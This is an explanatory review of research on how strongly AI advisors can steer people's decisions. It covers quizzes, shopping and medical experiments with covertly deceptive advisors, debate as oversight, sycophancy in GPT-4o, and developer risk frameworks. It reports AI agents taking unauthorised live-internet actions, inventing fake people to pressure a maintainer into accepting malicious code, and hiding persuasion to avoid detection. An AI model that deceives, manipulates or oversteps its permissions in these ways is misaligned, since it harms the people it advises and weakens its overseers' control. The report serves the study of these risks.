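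Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, did this with single written messages from 24 models, which they showed to 25,982 Americans. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). A tenfold increase in size therefore adds

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points

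The 2025 experiments used conversations and measured training computing power rather than model size, so the 2024 slope must be converted before the two slopes can be compared. Making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times the computing power, so the 2024 slope becomes about 1.45 points per tenfold increase in computing power. If the amount of text stays the same, the slope is 2.9 points.

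| Experiment | Extra effect for ten times the computing power (points) |
|---|---|
| Single messages, 2024 | 1.45 to 2.9 |
| Conversations, all models, 2025 | 1.59 |
| Conversations, models with identical later training, 2025 | 1.83 |
| Conversations, models with their developers' own later training, 2025 | 0.32 (uncertain, between −1.2 and 1.9) |

These slopes are shallow. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, adding ten points would take about two million times as much.

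Size is only part of what makes a model capable. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but the gap of 3.5 points between them is what the trend would predict from about 160 times the computing power. OpenAI achieved this by changing the later stages of training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expect future gains to come more from training methods than from larger models. Training methods can improve suddenly and are harder to forecast from a graph.

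The 2024 paper also shows how a forecast of this kind can fail. It found that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stuck to the subject. The best models already did both perfectly, so the researchers predicted that single messages would soon stop getting more persuasive. That may well be right, but it doesn't cover conversations. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more.

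Comparisons of successive models have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three to five studies of each. Chen and colleagues tested one set of models in August 2025 and a newer set that November. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted 15.9 per cent of people in the first test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7 per cent in the second, so the newer model seems no more persuasive on that issue.

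However, the second test was probably harder, because every chatbot had to argue against what the participant already believed. Grok 4 took part in both, and its effect fell from 12.7 to 10.7 percentage points. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from about 3 points to 6, and OpenAI's models went from 1 point behind Grok 4 to 4 points ahead. Each of the original figures has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so these changes are only a hint of progress. That hint fits an earlier experiment by the same group, in which an older Claude model did no better than campaign adverts.

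The effects measured in 2025 and 2026 don't suggest a rapid rise in persuasiveness either. Models instructed to use facts moved opinions by 10.6 points on average in 2025, and those in the later contest with the debaters moved them by about 13. This is only a rough comparison, because the issues were different and the later experiments used only leading models. The later effect is still below the 15.9 points that the most persuasive combinations reached in 2025.

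The evidence so far supports a gradual rise in AI persuasiveness, with occasional jumps when developers change how they train or use their models. It doesn't cover the newest systems, because the latest experiment ended in May 2026. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports much larger gains for more capable models, but its listener was a small language model, which may be easier to convince than a person.

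### How an advisor's position differs

The participants in these trials had little at stake and little reason to check what they heard. A manager about to sign a large contract can take a week to decide and ask a colleague, and she may know the subject better. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most of this research concerns public policy and uses British and American participants, so it may be a poor guide to decisions in a firm or a hospital.

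Other differences suggest that the trials underestimate an advisor's influence. The AI had about 15 minutes to persuade someone who had never dealt with it before. It had no record of good advice, didn't choose which options the person saw, and usually knew nothing that she couldn't have looked up. If the advantages it lacked matter as much as the theoretical models and Rushing's argument imply, a system that gained them could become much more influential without arguing any better.

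People in these trials could also see that someone was trying to persuade them, and in the election experiments they knew it in advance (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing more about the persuader's motives can make people resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting misconceptions about economics among people who thought it was politically biased. A misaligned advisor would therefore have reason to present its case as neutral help.

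Researchers told the models to argue, and in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues the chatbots did so in every conversation. In the second, Claude refused once. These results show what the models can do on request, but not how often a system with aims of its own would try to steer anyone. Most political opinions also have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't measure whether a participant who changes her mind is better or worse off. To estimate the safety margin, they need tasks that have a right answer and an advisor that is trying to steer the decider towards a wrong one.

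## Experiments in which the advisor works against the person deciding

A quiz suits this kind of experiment because every question has a right answer and the advisor can argue for the wrong one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that paid 888 people for right answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. A fifth of the people worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another participant who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the advisor was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

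A follow-up used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, a partly different set of questions and its own group of people working alone.

| Advisor | Right answers alone | With truthful advice | With deceptive advice | Steering share when deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 23% |

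A deceptive Claude that filled in the answers itself would get every one wrong. People working alone got 29.8 per cent wrong, and with its advice they got 44.9 per cent wrong, so the steering share is

(44.9 − 29.8) ÷ (100 − 29.8) = 22 per cent

The quiz takers still got 55 per cent right, so the safety margin is 55 percentage points. But they scored 15 points lower than they would have alone.

In theory, a decider who knows how often her advisor lies and reasons correctly can't do worse on average by listening. Across truthful and deceptive advice together, people advised by Claude answered about 69 per cent of questions correctly, slightly below the 70 per cent that people managed alone. People with human advisors did exactly as well as people working alone, and people advised by DeepSeek did almost 5 points worse. If people had responded in the same way to an advisor that lied less often,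 consulting Claude would have improved their accuracy once it was truthful on more than 55 per cent of questions, and consulting DeepSeek would have done so at 68 per cent. However, people would probably trust a more honest advisor more, and each of its lies would then do more damage.

The quiz takers learned to follow Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on. The rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the last. Their response to its truthful advice didn't change detectably. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. These people went along with Claude 72.6 per cent of the time before that happened and 60.5 per cent afterwards. The same experience with a human advisor made almost no difference.

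This defence works only if the decider already knows some of the answers. Claude had to lie on randomly chosen questions, but an advisor free to choose could tell the truth where the decider was likely to know the answer and lie only on the other questions.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human advisors wrote 14. But when Liu and colleagues tested several features of the language together, only Claude's heavier use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" clearly helped explain its lead. The analysis counted words without considering their context, so these words may just be a sign of a confident style that people find convincing.

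### A shopping assistant with a hidden sponsor

Most advisors with an aim of their own are trying to make a sale, like the purchasing system that favoured signed contracts, and not to make the decider wrong for its own sake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, of which a random fifth counted as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

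Without any steering, readers would have chosen sponsored books about 20 per cent of the time by chance. An assistant that ordered the books itself could have raised that share to 100 per cent.

| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Steering share | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 3% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral wording | 26.8% | 9% | 3.6% |
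| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 52% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 44% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 26% | 9.5% |

(The last column counts readers who noticed no bias as having an accuracy of zero.)

The steering share of 52 per cent is more than twice what Claude achieved in the quiz. One likely reason is that quiz takers often knew the answer, while readers choosing among unfamiliar books had little basis for questioning the assistant's opinion. Readers also had less to lose. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the chosen book, more than 60 per cent took the dollar, although the average catalogue price was $7.40.

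That offer is also the closest the experiment comes to measuring harm. Between 30 and 39 per cent of readers kept their book, with no significant differences between the groups, so readers who had followed the assistant valued their choice about as much as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose assistant had tried to persuade them, and by 1 point among those who had used the search page. The assistant steered readers strongly with little measurable loss to them, partly because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the others. A real sponsor might pay most to promote products that people would otherwise not choose.

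Readers in the warned group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw a label on each one, yet their rate of sponsored choices was only 5.7 points lower than that of the group without the warning. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The comparison is also weaker than one between groups recruited together, because the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers learned something about the book from the label, but that it didn't help them see the chatbot's arguments as sales talk.

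When the assistant hid its persuasion, the steering share fell by half, while the share of readers who reported any bias fell by a third, from 22.3 to 14.6 per cent. An advisor trying to avoid detection may therefore have to hold back, which gives monitoring some value even when it seldom catches anything.

The assistants promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives look worse. They attached doubts and caveats to the other books or gave them a flat line or two, while descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer. Those two habits were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, but the models chose when to use them, so they may not have caused those choices. The assistants rarely made things up, but they often embellished, and did so 43 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Fact-checking might expose some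 of the embellishment but wouldn't make up for the flat descriptions of the alternatives.

A user could instead ask the assistant to treat every option equally. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request for a table, thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The experiment tested what the models wrote. Finding out whether people choose better from the table would require another experiment with human readers. The request also can't restore a product that the assistant never mentions.

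### Hidden aims in money, health and personal troubles

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave the advisor an aim that was bad for the user. Their 233 participants each considered three imaginary decisions, about either purchases or personal troubles such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a shopper looking for a fitness tracker, for example, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one well over her budget, and a cheap one that needed a subscription.

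Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the assistant was meant to help. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had access to the participant's personality scores.

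| Assistant | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful response to a personal trouble | Shoppers who found it helpful | Shoppers who mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 28.9% |

The hidden aim added about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden aim, which would reduce that gap from 33 points to 26.5.) Everyone had an assistant, so these differences show how much worse people did than with honest advice. They can't be used to calculate a steering share or to show whether people would have done better alone. The neutral assistant's figure is also surprisingly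 high. That assistant may have given some poor advice, or people may change imaginary choices easily when a mistake has no consequences.

The list of tactics made the assistant no more effective, and more than twice as many shoppers mentioned signs of a hidden motive. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about hidden motives directly, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

A much larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind found a similar result about tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in each conversation, such as getting the user to put money into the riskier of two fictional funds. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in the other. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3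 per cent of its replies were manipulative in the first version and 8.8 per cent in the second. Yet the two versions usually changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less success, while casting doubt on the user's surroundings or disparaging other groups correlated with more, but the tactics may not have caused these differences.

The topic of the conversation mattered more than the tactics. Gemini had its largest effects on investments and its smallest on health supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than a set of on-screen information cards did. The cards were the comparison throughout, and they also argued for one side. The effects therefore measure how much more a conversation moved people than one-sided text did, and probably understate how far the AI moved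 people from what they would have decided alone. Neither fund was objectively the right choice, so the finance studies can't measure how much the advice harmed anyone.

These results complicate the common defence of training people to spot guilt trips and false urgency, because those methods added least to the advisor's influence. An advisor that favoured one option but otherwise behaved like a helpful assistant steered people about as well without them.

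### Wrong advice to doctors

Experts should be harder to mislead, since they can check advice against their own knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the best-known test, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

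| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Highest possible steering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

These figures don't include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. The last column therefore assumes that they would have done as well alone as with correct suggestions, and counts any wrong rating as a success for the system. If the inexperienced group would have been right only 60 per cent of the time alone, its steering share would be 67 per cent.

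The planted errors served no aim, but an advisor with an aim could exploit the same trust. Suppose it advises an inexperienced radiologist on a hundred scans and gives wrong suggestions only on the two that matter to its aim. At the rates above, she would get an average of 1.6 of those two wrong. Her overall accuracy would fall only from 79.7 to 78.5 per cent, which a hospital reviewing her results would be unlikely to notice. According to the review, the high error rate and the simulated system make the figures a poor guide to ordinary practice.

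A larger simulation with 223 health professionals did have a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, wrong AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10 per cent can't rise tenfold. A tenfold rise in the odds would raise a clinician's accuracy from 50 to 91 per cent. The review also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong recommendations.

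Language models produce the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors working with a current language model showed significant automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of over-reliance on a system that made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient.

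But doctors don't always follow the model's advice. In an earlier randomised study that the same paper describes, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well by itself. Doctors can evidently ignore good advice as well as accept bad advice, and telling them to be more sceptical could help them reject the bad advice but also make them ignore more of the good.

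A doctor can check reasons more easily than a bare verdict, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that much of the research on doctors and language models assessed whether the model's diagnosis was correct, not how its explanation affected the doctor. There is even less evidence on training. Some studies suggest that doctors gain more from a language model after a course in using AI, but a course that helps them use good advice doesn't necessarily help them reject bad advice.

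### One advisor or two opposing ones

A second opinion has better experimental support, at least when it comes from someone with the opposite aim. Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI compare "consultancy", in which one advisor argues for an answer that may be wrong, with debate, in which two advisors argue for different answers.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, used people as both experts and judges. The experts had read a story, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. Judges were right in 74 per cent of cases with a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and in 84 per cent with two opposing experts. The 74 per cent figure covers both honest and dishonest experts. The dishonest ones misled judges in at most 52 per cent of their cases, which would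 be the rate if the honest ones had always convinced the judge.

About half the errors with a single expert arose because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expected this to get worse as experts became more skilful, and they found some sign of it when they compared human experts with the AI debaters of the time. The humans, who were more skilful, made debate more accurate but made consultancy, where a single expert gives advice, less accurate.

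In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the debates with AI models. Human judges who couldn't read the text were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after a debate. When they selected for more persuasive debaters, the judges became more accurate. Persuasiveness is a danger in a lone advisor, but in these debates it also helped the debater telling the truth.

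Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, using weaker AI models as judges instead of humans. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics and coding. They also let the advisors choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a real advisor behaves. Judges still accepted the wrong answer less often after a debate than after a consultation.

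These designs usually guarantee that somebody argues for the truth. Two shopping assistants with the same sponsor would give no such guarantee.

### How people misjudge AI advisors, and which ones they choose

The trust-region rule requires a decider to discount advice according to how likely the advisor is to share her aims, so she needs a sound estimate of that likelihood. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people can make such an estimate. Participants made economic choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing it and playing against others. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close.

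In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the AI to choose much as they would themselves. People with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better. Participants predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than the AI's.

He and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose an AI's choices are off by b, so a user who lets it decide loses b². She notices only a fraction r of the error, so she expects to lose r²b². If r is one half, she expects a quarter of the true loss. Suppose also that she would lose 0.5 in time and effort by deciding for herself. When b is 1.6, she expects to lose 0.64 by handing the decision over, so she decides for herself and loses 0.5. If the developer improves the AI until b is 1.2, she expects to lose only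 0.36, so she hands the decision over and actually loses 1.44. She is worse off even though the AI is better aligned. The figures are invented, and the experiment measured people's beliefs about the AI but did not observe whether they delegated too much.

The same mistake can affect advice. A user who assumes a chatbot weighs risk and money as she does has no reason to adjust its recommendations to account for different aims. He and colleagues note a related problem with competence. They cite an experiment in which access to GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks that were beyond the model but looked similar to ones it did well.

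People also have their own ideas about what makes a good advisor. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who puts family first, one advisor said to keep the family time because being present matters. Another gave the same advice because it would leave them free for a bigger job later. The third said to take the promotion because the money would support their children.

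When participants chose which advisor they would ask, they most often (in 40 per cent of cases) picked the one that appealed to the value they ranked higher but recommended the decision this value seemed to count against. They may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who understood them. Park and colleagues also inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person favoured, without asking what that person would do. Still, a misaligned advisor could exploit this preference by learning the user's values from what she writes and presenting its own recommendation in those terms, as the assistants in the bookshop did when they matched their sales talk to the reader's tastes.

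Participants were more cautious when they imagined letting an advisor act on their behalf than when choosing one to consult. The share who wanted none of the three advisors rose from 12 per cent to 38 per cent, and preferences shifted towards the advisor that agreed with them on both the decision and the reasons.

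## Observations of AI systems in use, and how developers treat persuasion risk

Records of ordinary use show how people treat an AI's advice when they have to live with the consequences. But unlike in an experiment, researchers don't choose the advisor's aim or decide what counts as a good choice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could distort users' beliefs about reality, or in which users could adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own or hand over decisions that depend on their values. They mainly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next or what they really value.

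A small Claude model first filtered out conversations where none of the patterns was likely, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each pattern. Where the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her.

| Pattern | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
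|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgments handed over | between 0.017% and 0.076% | none found |
| Decisions handed over | 0.017% | 0.018% |

(The rate for severe cases of handing over decisions is the one in 6,000 given in BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. The last column also counts conversations with moderate potential, so it can be the larger of the two.)

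These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three patterns, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

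The rates are less certain than they look. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Severe cases are so rare that even a few false alarms could greatly inflate their rate. If the method wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and few people return to a chatbot to tell it that they regret following its advice.

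### What users did with the advice

Claude seldom invented facts in these conversations. When it risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by agreeing too emphatically. Some users described ordinary events as proof of a conspiracy against them, and Claude confirmed their interpretation. Users typically asked for this confirmation and then built on it, so the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

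The users who handed over decisions are closer to the purchasing manager. Some asked Claude what to say to a partner or an employer, received a complete script, and apparently sent it unchanged. They could have edited or rejected any message, but if someone sends whatever the system writes, a misaligned system could steer that person's decisions about as well as if it had access to their account. Users were more likely to show signs of actual harm when they treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it, though the study can't establish that either caused the harm.

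Nobody can calculate a steering share from these conversations, because there is no evidence that Claude was pursuing an aim in them and no comparison group of similar people who decided alone. The method would also be poor at catching an advisor that did have an aim. Opus 4.5 could detect flattery or an obvious falsehood in a transcript, but not the omission of a better supplier from a list. It is also from the same family as the models it rated, so it may share some of their blind spots.

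Each rating covers a single conversation, whereas an advisor may influence someone over months. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in depth and note that realistic evidence on cumulative use is scarce. Sharma and colleagues do have data over a longer period, from users who chose to send feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. In these data, moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but a change in who was sending feedback could also explain it.

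### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A clearer case of a change in the advisor itself came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the new version was sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI blamed its training method for giving too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

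Flattery can harm people without steering them towards any particular outcome. Suppose a hundred managers each consider one offer, and fifty lean towards signing. Without an assistant, ten on each side would change their minds after some thought, and be right to do so. A flattering assistant persuades all hundred to stick with their first opinion, so twenty managers make the wrong decision. But the managers sign fifty contracts either way, so an advisor that wanted signatures gains nothing and its steering share is zero.

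The GPT-4o episode shows that a developer can release an advisor with a harmful tendency that nobody intended. It doesn't show that a chatbot can steer people toward its own goals, because GPT-4o was agreeing with its users. An advisor trying to get every contract signed would have to change the minds of the fifty managers who leaned against signing, which is harder. Users noticed GPT-4o's tendency quickly because the change of tone was so obvious. They would have had much less to notice if the model had behaved normally except when asked about one large contract.

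Approval ratings would not expose such an advisor either. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns. They also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score a chatbot's replies. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. A firm that judged its advisor by staff satisfaction could make the same mistake.

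### Incidents in which AI agents reached real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved systems that could act. In July, AI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later established that the agents were running on its own models, with their usual refusals of cyber requests reduced. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some work with advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. The company then added network isolation and other controls. A system that can only send text to one reader has no such access, so limiting an AI to an advisory role offers real protection in this respect.

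However, an AI system that only makes recommendations may still have tools for research. If the purchasing system can browse the web and email suppliers for quotations, it can affect the world before the manager reads its advice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem when it gave agents open internet access so that they could download what they needed for a test. Some agents used the access to approach real people.

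AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July, using seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The change needed a human maintainer's approval, so the agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

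At that point the agent was in much the same position as an advisor, because it could make a proposal but only a person could accept it. The maintainer refused, but this was one attempt on one person, and even a method that succeeds nine times out of ten will sometimes fail on the first try. The agent was also a stranger with no record of good work, which makes refusal easier. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

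The invented people, like the prosecutor's copies of one report under different letterheads, make one source look like several. An advisor without tools can't invent people this way, but it can influence colleagues who also consult it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. If an agent could deceive any one reviewer 20 per cent of the time, requiring two independent approvals would cut its success rate to 4 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if both reviewers heard from the same invented people.

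The incident is better evidence of whether a model will deceive people than of how well it can. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence in pursuing the task. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs without this fault. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that the people were real. The figure of ten runs in 122 isn't a reliable rate, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

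### How OpenAI classifies persuasion

Companies that build advanced AI publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from "low" to "critical". By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

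OpenAI then removed persuasion from the framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It would deal with persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or as part of its existing rules.

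OpenAI didn't specify in that announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails. A slow shift in public opinion is neither instantaneous nor clearly beyond remedy, but the harm can be instantaneous and beyond remedy if an advisor talks an operator into a single act that can't be undone. The limits on campaigning address a different problem, in which a customer uses the model to influence other people. A misaligned advisor misleads the customer, who has broken no rule.

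OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which is meant to satisfy a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CIO Dive, the code makes developers responsible for reducing the harm their systems might do and requires technical documentation for EU officials to review. In the framework, OpenAI lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of ability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

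OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its main framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but on 1 September its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI summarised its defences that November as alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

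### Google DeepMind and other developers

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory in March 2026, when it published the experiments in which Gemini pursued a covert goal.

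The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. If a model comes close to a critical level, the company analyses the risk and prepares a response. If the model reaches that level, the company must support its assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. The April version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, though not for manipulation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

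Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" use a model to cause harm. It groups misalignment separately, with the risk that AI speeds up AI research. A model that manipulates its own user for its own ends therefore does not fit clearly into either category. xAI similarly assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyber attacks, and separately from loss of control, in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory also assesses persuasion and strategic deception as separate risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

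Outside testers have also concentrated on misuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* examines how often models, when asked, try to persuade people of conspiracy theories and other extreme positions. Terrorist groups or political campaigners could exploit models that comply. In August 2025, four leading models tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics. Later GPT and Claude models tried less often, while Gemini tried more often. A model could pass such a test by refusing the requests and still give biased advice to someone who had asked for an honest opinion.

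### Whether advice-only use counts as a safeguard

The safeguards listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and in Google DeepMind's general rules for accepting risk do not include restricting a model to advice. But OpenAI does consider how it releases a model, and Google DeepMind considers the "scope of the deployment" when it judges the remaining risk of misuse. A developer could argue on either basis that a model without tools is safer. Neither company specifies how much weight to give the restriction, or how persuasive a model would have to be before the restriction no longer counted.

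The nearest thing to such a limit is the second of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which a model reaches if it can reliably evade many methods of detection. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can hide flaws in software so well that they "survive expert review". Human approval would give little protection against such a model. OpenAI describes this tier, too, as exploratory, and doesn't connect it with advice.

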